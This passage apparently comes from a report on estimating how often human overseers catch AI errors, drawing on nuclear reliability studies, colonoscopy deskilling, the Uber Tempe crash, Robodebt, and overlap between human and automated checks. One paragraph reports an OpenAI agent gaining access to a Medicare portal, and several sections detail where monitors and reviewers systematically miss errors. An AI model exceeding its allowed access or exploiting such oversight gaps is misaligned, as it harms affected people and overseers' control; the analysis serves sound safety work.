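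SPAR-H's eight factors are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, interface quality, fitness for duty, and work processes. None of them directly covers what an overseer stands to lose by objecting. A doctor with a clear screen, good training and plenty of time would get an excellent rating, even if they could lose their licence for prescribing against a NarxCare score. The list also has no factor for how rarely errors occur, although radiologists missed far more cancers when cancers were rare. An analyst who uses SPAR-H for AI oversight has to account for both separately.

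### How well the methods predict real performance

The largest test of these methods, reported in NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), compared their predictions with the performance of real crews. Fourteen licensed crews responded to accidents in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions, covering 15 ways a crew could fail. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing how the crews had done.

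The crews' performance depended heavily on the information they had. In one scenario, a tube ruptured in a steam generator and the crew had to identify and isolate the damaged unit. All 14 crews did this in the basic version, but 7 of the 14 did not in a harder version where some of the radiation readings had also failed. In another scenario, the steam generators were losing their water supply and two of the three water-level readings were wrong. Seven of ten crews failed to start emergency cooling before the generators dried out. Trends in the water level were on display, but the crews were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the supply. This scenario is probably the study's closest parallel to AI oversight, where the evidence of an error may be on the screen while the overseer is busy with something else.

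Predictions for the hardest tasks tended to be too optimistic. Some of the most overoptimistic came from a team at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, which used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP.

| Task | Crews that failed | Failure probability the team predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest task in the tube-rupture scenarios | All | 2.5% |
| Reduce pressure quickly, harder version | 2 of 14 | 2.5% |
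| Reduce pressure quickly, basic version | 1 of 14 | 0.4% |
| Start emergency cooling late, after missing the first chance | 0 of 7 | 31.2% |

A prediction of 2.5% can't be reconciled with a task that every crew failed, though one or two failures among 14 crews could be bad luck. NRC traces the error to the team's assumption that crews would understand the situation once they had opened the right procedure, which led the team to count only mistakes in carrying the procedure out. In the water-supply scenarios, the same team did include diagnosis, and its predictions were better overall. But it made a pessimistic assumption about the time available, which largely explains the 31.2%. An analyst of AI oversight would make the first mistake by assuming that a reviewer who opens a document will understand it.

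No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low. This undermines the common regulatory practice of using a supposedly cautious method to obtain an upper limit on the risk. ASEP's developer expected it to be cautious, yet it produced the 2.5% figure.

The disagreement is hard to express as a single number. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes the spread between the methods' results and the experiment as "close to three digits", presumably nearly a factor of 1,000. Part of that spread may come from the small number of crews in the experiment. If none of 14 crews fails a task, the 90% range for the true failure probability runs from about 0.01% to 13%, so results on the easy tasks could hardly show that a low prediction was wrong. The evidence against the methods is much stronger for the hard tasks, where crews failed often.

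Some of the disagreement comes from the analysts. The NRC found that teams chose different performance-shaping factors for the same task and rated them differently. Some teams identified the right problems in their written analysis but left them out of the calculation. The factors' definitions also overlapped, so an analyst could count one problem twice. This could easily happen in the SPAR-H example above, where the reviewer may be stressed because time is short. Counting only the shortage of time lowers the error probability from 0.67 to 0.50.

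The study couldn't fully separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it, because most of the teams used different methods. The NRC therefore ran a follow-up in an American plant's simulator, with several teams applying the same method. It reports significant agreement between the two studies' findings.

### What the predictions are still good for

Defenders of human reliability analysis can reply that it doesn't need exact probabilities to be useful. An operator deciding whether to improve a display or hire another reviewer needs to know which would help more, and a method could rank the two options correctly even if all its probabilities were ten times too low. NRC's assessors gave more weight to whether a method ranked the tasks correctly than to whether its numbers matched the failure rates.

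Many of the analyses also ranked the tasks wrongly, especially in the tube-rupture scenarios. Others got the order right but gave very easy and very hard tasks error probabilities that differed by less than a factor of ten. A SPAR-H ranking of working conditions is therefore a hypothesis, which the operator can test by changing one condition and repeating the seeded test.

The written analysis behind the numbers is easier to defend. Some methods require the analyst to describe how a crew might go wrong in a specific situation, instead of rating a list of factors. NRC found that these descriptions often matched what crews later did, and concluded that human reliability analysis can predict performance but needs important improvements. The richer descriptions did not reliably lead to better probabilities. For AI oversight, an analyst could describe how a reviewer might miss a wrong dose on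 a busy afternoon, use that description to choose the seeded errors for a test, and estimate the probability of a miss from the results.

The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, began work on IDHEAS partly to reduce the variation between analysts. The NRC has since funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to review the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA converts working conditions into error probabilities. Xiao and colleagues still name scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

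### Human error and AI failure in one calculation

Most human reliability analysis covers human error but not machine failure. Wen tried to combine the two for chemical plants and similar industries, using layer of protection analysis. The analyst starts with how often a dangerous event begins, then multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails. Wen's typical failure probabilities are 1% for an automatic control loop and 10% for an operator responding to an alarm. If a dangerous event begins once a year and an accident requires both safeguards to fail, an accident occurs about once in 1,000 years.

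Wen mostly uses "AI" to mean sensors, alarms and automatic shutdowns that run fixed programs. People take over when the automatic system fails, usually after an alarm. No alarm goes off when a language model invents a court case, so the 10% figure can't be used to estimate how often a lawyer would miss the error.

Wen's second tool, the Bayesian network, is more useful here. It is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event can depend on others. Unlike simple multiplication, it can represent a condition that makes both the AI system and the overseer perform worse.

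Suppose an office is busy for 20% of its cases. In quiet periods, the model fails on 1% of cases and staff catch 80% of the failures. In busy periods, staff give the model harder work, so it fails on 3%, and they catch only 50%. The share of all cases that end in an uncaught failure is:

0.8 × 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.46%

An analyst who averaged the two inputs separately would use a failure rate of 1.4% and a catch rate of 74%, and get an uncaught failure rate of 0.36%. This estimate is about a fifth too low because more than 40% of the failures occur when staff are least likely to notice them. Calculating the rate separately for quiet and busy periods corrects the error.

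A network needs a probability for every combination of conditions, and Wen acknowledges that these usually come from expert judgement. One remedy is to enter ranges instead of single values. Wen also points out that people and automatic systems can work against each other. In the Boeing 737 Max accidents, flight-control software called MCAS counteracted the pilots' corrections. An estimate that counted the pilots as a safeguard would have had to include the chance that the software would counteract them.

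More recent research often uses AI in a different role. Xiao and colleagues review systems that monitor operators for signs of fatigue or overload, or that help analysts carry out a human reliability analysis. These tools might supply better data on when people make mistakes, but they don't estimate how often an overseer catches an AI system's errors. Analysts still have to build that estimate from separate parts, using a measured catch rate wherever possible.

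### Skill loss

In SPAR-H, the analyst rates an overseer's experience and training at one point in time, so the rating doesn't account for any skill the overseer later loses by relying on the AI system.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the software. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

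Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

These percentages count all patients, including the many who have no adenoma to find, so they are lower than the doctors' catch rates. If 40% of patients in both periods had an adenoma, the share of those patients in whom doctors found one fell from 71% to 56%, and the miss rate rose from 29% to 44%. The 40% is an illustration, but if the true figure were lower, the miss rate would rise by a larger proportion.

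The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. One possibility is workload, since the centres went from 795 examinations in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, counting those with and without AI, and doctors in a hurry find fewer growths. The detection rate with AI was also oddly low at 25.3%, below what the doctors had achieved before AI was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or conditions may have become worse for every examination.

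Even if the software did cause the decline, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they had got used to a machine pointing things out, in which case they might recover quickly without it. The study's results don't show whether the doctors lost skill or attention. They are reason enough to measure unassisted performance before and after installing a system, but a weak basis for assuming a 6-point decline in another profession.

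Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim about AI agents, summarised as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, but they still have to take over in the rare, difficult cases it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users of AI agents approve one request after another until they stop paying attention. They lose track of what the agent is doing and get less practice at the underlying work. Newcomers may never learn the skill.

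The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth, confident outputs over those that prompt users to check them. Errors would then become harder to spot while users were getting worse at spotting them. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how developers train models, and they have no measured case of it.

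Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge the results of search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine evaluates a document, while someone supervising an agent has to follow a plan with many steps as it unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired user may not read an explanation, and that the explanation may be wrong.

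The reply about adaptation is the less convincing of the two. It shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people get worse at it over the years. The paper's direct evidence of decline is users' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, neither of which measures how many errors an overseer catches. The paper also treats fatigue and lost skill as parts of one problem. Estimating risk requires separating them, because fatigue builds up over hours and can be reversed by a break, while skill fades over months and takes practice to recover.

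Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shorter shifts and fewer requests for approval to counter fatigue, and regular work without AI to counter the loss of skill. They also recommend that users record their own view before they see the system's answer. Doing so did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment in the previous section, but that experiment lasted a single session, so it couldn't test whether the practice preserves skill over a year. Planted errors could reveal either fatigue or lost skill, and an operator could give users who miss them a break or retraining. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

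An analyst needs catch rates from at least two dates to include skill loss in an estimate. Suppose staff catch 80% of seeded errors when the system is new and 74% six months later. If the catch rate keeps falling by one percentage point a month, it will be 56% after two years, and the miss rate will have risen from 20% to 44%. The decline might also level off, or reverse when new staff arrive, so the analyst should calculate the harm for a constant catch rate as well as a falling one. With 200 seeded errors in each test, a fall from 80% to 74% could be chance. The operator would need about 380 in each test for the 95% confidence interval for the change to exclude zero.

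## Estimating the effect of management and outside institutions

Managers are responsible for many of the working conditions described in the previous section. Reviewers may be short of time because a manager set a target, or lose their skills because nobody scheduled practice without AI. An analyst who can trace how such decisions affect staff can estimate a new policy's effect on the catch rate before the operator adopts it. Courts, regulators and auditors also affect the estimate, mainly by how long they let a failure continue.

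### From system to action to management

Conventional risk analysis concentrates on the physical system. It can include the probability that an engine fails, but it leaves out why staff maintained the engine badly. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) proposes a way to connect physical failures to the reasons behind staff's actions, called System-Action-Management (SAM). A companion paper by Paté-Cornell and Murphy draws on three studies that used SAM, on the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the heat shield of NASA's space shuttle, and the risks to patients under anaesthesia.

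The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates the method with a ship that loses engine power near a coast. The analyst builds the model in three levels:

1. System: the ship loses power, drifts, runs aground, and spills oil through a hole in the hull. Each event has a probability that depends on the events before it and on conditions such as the height of the waves.
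2. Actions: the quality of maintenance affects how likely the ship is to lose power. The skill of the captain and crew affects whether they can control the drift.
3. Management: budgets and schedules affect maintenance, and personnel policy affects the crew's skill.

To find the probability of a failure under a given policy, the analyst takes each action people might choose, multiplies its probability under that policy by the probability of failure if they choose it, and adds up the results:

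P(failure | policy) = Σ P(action | policy) × P(failure | action)

The same calculation works for people who check an AI system's reports. Suppose reviewers miss 15% of the errors in reports they read in full and 60% of the errors in reports they skim. With a target of 20 reports an hour, they read 30% in full and miss 46.5% of all errors (0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.6). With a target of 10 an hour, they read 80% in full and miss 24%. If 10,000 reports contain 200 errors, 93 get through under the faster target and 48 under the slower one. Training that reduced the misses in fully read reports from 15% to 10% would stop only three of the 93, because reviewers under the faster target read only 30% of reports in full.

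One management decision can affect several steps. Suppose a budget cut worsens maintenance, which doubles the chance that a ship loses power, and also leaves the crew less skilled, which doubles the chance that a drifting ship runs aground. Groundings that follow a loss of power become four times as likely, but separate studies of maintenance and crew skill would each find only a doubling.

The National Academies' text also criticises a risk study of shipping in Prince William Sound, Alaska, which assumed that human error caused 80% of the risk and technical failure the rest. The proportion varies widely between systems and types of accident. An analyst who traces a failure back far enough will nearly always reach somebody's decision, so the "human" share depends on where the analyst stops. The split can also count one mistake twice, as a human error and as the technical failure it caused.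 For the same reasons, there is little point in asking what percentage of an AI system's risk is human. An operator would learn more from an estimate of how much lowering the hourly target would change the harm.

The least certain number in such an estimate is likely to be the probability that a policy leads people to act in a certain way. Seeded tests can measure how many errors reviewers miss when they skim, but not how many more reports they will skim under a new target. The best evidence would come from a trial in which the operator gives half its reviewers the new target for a month and compares their reading times with the other half's.

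### When a worker takes a shortcut

SAM needs the effect of a policy on behaviour as an input. A principal-agent model can be used to estimate this effect from what the worker gains or loses. In such a model, a principal hires an agent but can't observe everything the agent does. *Shortcuts in Complex Engineering Systems* (Garber and Paté-Cornell, 2012) uses one to study when people secretly cut corners while developing an engineered system. The principal sets payments, penalties and inspections. The agent first decides how hard to work and, if the project falls behind schedule, whether to take a shortcut. A probabilistic risk analysis then estimates how likely the system is to fail as a result.

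The checking rule earlier in this report described how a user decides whether one check is worth the effort. This model adds an employer who sets the rewards and a worker whose early effort affects whether there is any temptation later.

Suppose a reviewer earns a $200 bonus for finishing a batch of AI outputs on time. A reviewer who falls behind can still finish on time by approving the remaining outputs unread. An inspection would reveal the unread approvals, and the reviewer would lose the bonus and pay a penalty worth $800. With normal effort, the reviewer falls behind on half of the batches. Extra effort from the start reduces this to 10%, but costs the reviewer the equivalent of $60 a batch.

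| | Employer inspects 10% of batches | Employer inspects 25% of batches |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from a shortcut when late | $100 | −$50 |
| What a late reviewer does | Takes the shortcut | Finishes late |
| Average payoff with normal effort | $150 | $100 |
| Average payoff with extra effort | $130 | $120 |
| What the reviewer chooses | Normal effort | Extra effort |
| Batches with a shortcut | 50% | None |

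The extra inspections make shortcuts unprofitable and give the reviewer a reason to avoid falling behind. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in a batch they check properly and 20% in a batch they rush, the catch rate rises from 50% to 80%. Garber and Paté-Cornell likewise find that a well-chosen mix of payments, penalties and inspections can deter shortcuts and increase effort.

A shortcut stops being worthwhile once the chance of an inspection exceeds:

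bonus ÷ (bonus + penalty)

In the example this is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%. Garber and Paté-Cornell also consider agents with limited liability, whose losses are capped however much damage they do. If the employer can impose a penalty of at most $300, it has to inspect more than 40% of batches. It could inspect fewer if the reviewer were risk-averse, meaning that they mind a possible penalty more than its average cost.

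The employer could instead reduce the reward for finishing on time. With a $50 bonus and a 10% inspection rate, a shortcut costs the reviewer $35 on average, so nobody takes one. But extra effort is no longer worthwhile, and half of the batches finish late. The smaller bonus suits an operator whose late decisions do little harm, but not an emergency department.

The model assumes that workers know the inspection rate and respond only to money. But new staff won't know the rate, and some people would never approve a document unread. The model still gives an analyst three things to ask about: the reward for being on time, the penalty for taking a shortcut, and the chance that anyone finds out.

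### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail to connect the crash to the inputs of a risk estimate.

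The automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking when this could only make a crash less severe. The system relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over.

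The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before, and began to steer away 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. In terms of the three-part catch rate from the section on mapping, the action would probably have worked, but she didn't notice the danger in time to take it.

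NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car and the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of protection against automation complacency (the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails). The operator's record gives little reason to conclude that Uber only needed a better operator. She had completed Uber's training, driven the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

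Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. After a tablet made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. A colleague in the next seat had also been a reminder to pay attention.

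In an invented example, a lone operator stops 60% of dangerous errors, and a second person would stop half of the rest. Two people then stop 80%, so removing one doubles the share that gets through, from 20% to 40%. If the company also uses the spare staff to put twice as many cars on the road, the harm is four times as high. An estimate that treated the change as a staffing matter would miss both effects.

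Uber also had little chance of finding out that an operator was using a phone. The cars had cameras pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of this operator before the crash. Reviewing a small random sample might have been enough, since watching 5% of trips would have given supervisors about a 98% chance of catching someone who used a phone on all 73. Nobody knows whether this operator used hers on earlier trips. Uber could dismiss an operator for phone use, but in the principal-agent model even a severe penalty has little effect if workers don't expect an inspection.

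Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking in autonomous mode, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre also found in a track test that the system would avoid a test dummy or greatly reduce the car's speed at impact.

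Arizona did little to make up for these weaknesses. It didn't require companies testing with a person in the car to apply for permission or submit a safety plan, so Uber had submitted nothing. The NTSB listed the state transport department's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor. After the crash, Pennsylvania adopted guidance that asks companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator enhanced training. Applying for a permit is voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied, and the state asked each for more information before granting one.

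| Finding | Input it changes | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The operator looked down for nearly a third of the trip | Chance of noticing an error | At most about two-thirds, if dangers arise at random moments |
| Uber moved from two operators to one | Chance of noticing an error; number of cars in use | Lowers the first and may raise the second |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed videos | Chance that an inspection reveals a shortcut | Close to zero |
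| Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking | Catch rate of a technical check; loss per uncaught failure | Lowers the first and raises the second |
| Arizona reviewed no safety plan | Chance that an outsider stops unsafe testing before a crash | Close to zero |

The size of the last effect is hard to estimate. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether state regulations on automated vehicles made testing safer. An analyst can use a single crash to identify which inputs belong in the estimate, but needs other evidence to put a number on each.

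After the crash, Uber returned to two operators and installed cameras that sound an alert when the person driving looks away for several seconds. In 2026, after a series of outages linked to AI-assisted code changes, Amazon also added a second person by requiring sign-off from senior staff. Such a rule helps only if the senior staff have time to check. If they have less than a minute for each change, the analyst shouldn't assign them the catch rate of an expert reading carefully.

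### Indicators an analyst can observe

Both models need information about what happens inside an organisation. Managers may describe their staff as careful and their deadlines as reasonable, but an analyst can often check these claims against records.

| Indicator | Input it informs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per reviewer per day | Chance of noticing an error | The cases may have become harder |
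| Time per case, including the share finished very quickly | Chance of noticing an error | Reviewers can leave a case open while doing something else |
| Share of overrides that managers accept | Chance that an objection works | Staff may raise only the objections they expect to win |
| Penalties for delay and rewards for speed | Chance of acting on a doubt | Some pressure never appears in a contract |
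| Share of work that someone inspects at random | Chance of discovering a shortcut | Inspectors may be in a hurry too |

Paté-Cornell describes failure as demand on a system exceeding its capacity. Cases per reviewer is a measure of demand, but it can stay the same while the cases become much harder. The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), from the proceedings of a workshop on AI risk, describes a call centre that automated its easy calls. Workers' stress and anxiety increased because they no longer got a break between hard calls. An AI system that clears simple cases automatically could have the same effect on its reviewers.

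The analyst should report the number of overrides along with the share that managers accept. If managers accept 90% of overrides but reviewers submit only ten a year, reviewers may have learned to keep their other objections to themselves. The analyst should also ask how long managers take to respond, because accepting an override after the original decision has taken effect doesn't prevent the harm.

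A record of few incidents is a poor indicator because, as workshop speaker Cristina Banks pointed out, rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. Near misses deserve more attention. Paté-Cornell cites BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico, where people had ignored several near misses because none had led to disaster. More reports of near misses may mean that a system is getting more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to speak up, so the analyst should find out which before changing the estimate.

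The records also have to show how often checks were made. Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It kept records only of the checks that found an infraction, so nobody could work out what fraction of the operators it checked had broken the policy.

Many companies rate a risk by scoring its likelihood and impact. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue that these scores reflect the biases of whoever chooses them. More subjectivity enters when technical staff explain the results to executives. Murphy and Matthews propose replacing the scores with specific, observable criteria for likelihood and impact, partly to counter organisations' tendency to underestimate their own risks.

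This would make an estimate easier to check. Two analysts may never agree on whether oversight is "strong", but both can look up how many cases a reviewer handled last week. A manager would also find it harder to lower the risk score without changing anything.

But an observable number can still be a bad measure of risk. Somebody has to decide which indicators to include and how to weight them, so the estimate still depends on judgement, which a precise total may hide. Murphy and Matthews also motivate their proposal with US policies that call for AI systems to be "free from ideological bias", but those policies concern how AI systems behave and give little support for any particular way of scoring a company's risks.

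Indicators can also change behaviour for the worse once something depends on them. California requires companies to report how often their automated driving systems disengage during tests. The NTSB notes the criticism that a developer could lower this number by letting the system keep driving in more dangerous situations, while a more cautious developer would report more disengagements. A minimum review time per case could similarly lead reviewers to leave documents open without reading them.

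An indicator is most useful when it is connected to a measured catch rate. Suppose reviewers in seeded tests catch 80% of errors when they spend at least a minute on a case and 35% when they spend less. If the share of cases they finish in under a minute rises from 10% to 40%, the estimated catch rate falls from 75.5% to 62%, and about 55% more errors get through. The operator can recalculate the catch rate weekly from its logs and repeat the seeded test a few times a year. The test should include cases of similar difficulty in the fast and slow groups, since reviewers may finish some cases quickly only because those cases are easy.

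### How long a fault runs

Some failures keep recurring. A fault in software that makes thousands of similar decisions will harm new people every day until somebody stops it, and the people who stop it are often outside the organisation. A simple model is:

harm = wrong decisions per day × days until someone stops the fault

This estimate counts only wrong decisions that get past the operator's usual checks. Suppose a fault causes 100 of these a day. If complaints, journalists or lawsuits take an average of 600 days to expose the fault, and the operator then fixes it immediately, the fault will cause an average of 60,000 wrong decisions.

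Now suppose an auditor examines the system every 90 days and finds such a fault 70% of the time. A fault that begins at a random moment will wait 45 days on average for the first audit. Each audit that misses it adds another 90 days. The general formula, where d is the chance that one audit finds the fault, is:

mean days until discovery = interval ÷ 2 + interval × (1 − d) ÷ d

This gives an average of 45 + 90 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 84 days, and about 8,400 wrong decisions. The audits prevent 86% of the harm without making the model more accurate. If complaints can also expose the fault between audits, the average will be slightly lower.

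| Arrangement | Average days until stopped | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 600 | 60,000 |
| Audit every 90 days, finds the fault 70% of the time | 84 | 8,400 |
| Audit every 30 days, finds it 70% of the time | 28 | 2,800 |
| Audit every 90 days, finds it 20% of the time | 405 | 40,500 |
| Audit every 90 days, finds it 70% of the time, operator takes 120 days to act | 204 | 20,400 |
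| Audit every 90 days, always finds 70% of faults but never the other 30% | 212 | 21,200 |

The last row changes the formula's assumption that every audit is a fresh chance to find the fault. An auditor who repeats the same tests may miss the same fault every time, and the fault then runs for 600 days, as if there were no audits. Harm is then two and a half times as high as the formula predicts, even though the first audit still finds 70% of faults. An operator can investigate this by planting several kinds of faults in a copy of the system and recording which kinds auditors find.

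The formula also counts each wrong decision once, which suits a single unfair fine. Other decisions continue to hurt people. If a wrong decision cuts someone's care until the fault is corrected, the people affected first suffer for longest:

total days of harm = wrong decisions per day × (days until stopped)² ÷ 2

At 100 wrong decisions a day, a fault that runs for 60 days affects 6,000 people for an average of 30 days each, or 180,000 days of harm. A fault that runs for 600 days affects 60,000 people for an average of 300 days each, or 18 million days of harm. Stopping the fault ten times sooner prevents 99% of the harm.

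### Arkansas, Robodebt and a Medicare portal

The Arkansas home-care algorithm from the first section is an example of continuing harm, because each calculation set the hours of care a disabled person would receive. The state began using it in January 2016. About 860 days later, in May 2018, a state judge barred its use because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. A more careful announcement might have let the algorithm run for longer. A court may act against an inaccurate system only if the operator has broken a rule that the people affected can enforce, so an analyst shouldn't assume that inaccuracy will be enough.

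Australia's Robodebt scheme was automated but didn't use AI. It took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded money back if the result was higher than the income they had reported for a given fortnight. Someone who had worked for six months and then lost their job could appear to have been earning while unemployed. The scheme began in 2015, and the government stopped relying on this averaging alone in November 2019, after roughly 1,600 days. In May 2020, it promised refunds for about 470,000 debts, an average of about 290 for each of those days.

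That average hides the scheme's rapid growth. The scheme was small in its first year and expanded greatly in 2016, so stopping it early would have prevented far more harm than one would expect from the number of days. For a system that an operator plans to expand, the analyst should estimate wrong decisions separately for each stage, because an audit before the expansion is much more useful than one a year later.

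The duration model also needs a correction for what happened between discovery and action. The royal commission on Robodebt, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that the method was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, a tribunal also rejected individual debts on legal grounds, but those rulings didn't stop the scheme for everyone else. More frequent audits would have done little good if officials had ignored them as well. The days in the model therefore have two parts:

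days until stopped = days until discovery + days until someone with authority acts

If an audit shortens discovery from 600 days to 84, but the operator then takes 1,000 days to act, the total delay falls only from 1,600 days to 1,084. The analyst should ask who can order a halt, what they would lose by doing so, and whether they have ever done it. Recovering from the harm takes longer still, since a refund doesn't undo the years someone spent in debt.

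On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Those 84 days measure a delay in notification, during which the agency responsible for the portal couldn't look for altered records or stop others from getting in the same way. They don't show how long the agent could get in, or that it caused 84 days of harm, so multiplying them by a number of wrong decisions would be meaningless. For this kind of incident, the analyst should record when access began, when it ended, when the developer discovered it, and when the affected organisation could respond.

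## Allowing for checks that miss the same cases

Operators often put a second check behind the first, such as a colleague, a supervisor or another piece of software. If each check misses 20% of harmful errors, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 4% get through. This is right only if the checks fail independently, so that the second catches the first one's misses as often as it catches errors in general. The formula that always holds is:

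joint miss rate = first miss rate × second miss rate among the cases the first missed

If the second check misses half of the errors that reach it, 10% get through, two and a half times the expected 4%.

Two checks can miss the same cases even if the reviewers have no contact, because some errors are hard for any reviewer to catch. Suppose half of a system's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and two reviewers working separately each miss 5% of the obvious errors and 45% of the subtle ones. Each misses 25% overall, and multiplying those overall rates gives 6.25% as the share of errors that both miss. Multiplying within each type instead gives 0.25% of the obvious errors and 20.25% of the subtle ones, or 10.25% of all errors. The overlap grows if one reviewer also sees the other's verdict and is swayed by it.

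### People and Claude Code's automated check

Anthropic's test of 1,053 dangerous commands, described earlier, is unusual in showing how much two checks overlapped. Anthropic reported that people caught 143 commands, 6 of which the automated check missed, and that the automated check caught 937, 800 of which people missed. By subtraction, both caught 137 commands and neither caught 110.

| | Automated check caught it | Automated check missed it | Total |
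|---|---|---|---|
| People caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| People missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both checks missed 110 commands, which works out from these counts to a joint miss rate of 10.4%. If the misses were independent, the joint rate would be 9.5%, the product of the separate miss rates of 86.4% and 11.0%. Even complete overlap would have raised it only to 11.0%, the automated check's own miss rate.

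The effect of dependence is clearer among the 116 commands that the automated check missed. People caught 6 of them, or 5.2%, compared with 13.6% of all commands. If the checks had been independent, people would have caught about 16. An operator that assumed independence and placed reviewers like these behind the automated check would get less than 40% of the benefit it expected.

The 5.2% is based on a count of only six, so its 95% Wilson interval is wide, from about 2% to 11%. The testers were answering ordinary permission prompts and had no automated verdict to influence them, so the overlap probably arose because some commands looked less dangerous than others. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users may read a command less carefully than the testers did if they know it has already passed an automated check, or more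 carefully if they review only a few important changes.

### Radiologists and detection software

Researchers at City University London studied the same problem in breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the person reading it doesn't overlook them. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treated the reader and the software as one system. The system fails when the reader doesn't recall a patient with cancer for further tests:

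P(reader misses) = P(software marks the cancer) × P(reader misses, given a mark) + P(software misses the cancer) × P(reader misses, given no correct mark)

They first considered a simpler model in which the reader and the software search separately and the reader then judges whatever either finds. They rejected it because the software's marks might also change how the reader judges a feature. The formula above allows for any such influence, and the analyst applies it separately to each class of case. Their example uses realistic but invented values.

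| | Easy cancers (90% of cases) | Difficult cancers (10% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the software marks it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the software doesn't | 18% | 90% |

Readers miss 18.9% of cancers in this example. Making the software ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer lowers that only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are only a tenth of the total, lowers it to 17.1%. Even with perfect software, readers would miss 16.6%, because they sometimes dismiss a correct mark. These predictions assume that readers don't change their behaviour when the software improves. Strigini and colleagues also warn that a large gap between the last two rows doesn't prove that the marks help, because the "difficult" class may mix cancers that both the reader and the software find with cancers that neither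 can.

Real data showed a strong tendency for human readers and detection software to miss the same cancers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers, most of them radiologists, judged 60 cancers and 120 normal cases both with and without the software. Without it, they missed 14.0% of the cancers that the software marked correctly and 57.1% of those it didn't. Both the reader and the software missed the cancer in 14.3% of the readers' decisions about cancers. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives only 6.2%, so an analyst who assumed independence would have underestimated the joint rate by more than half.

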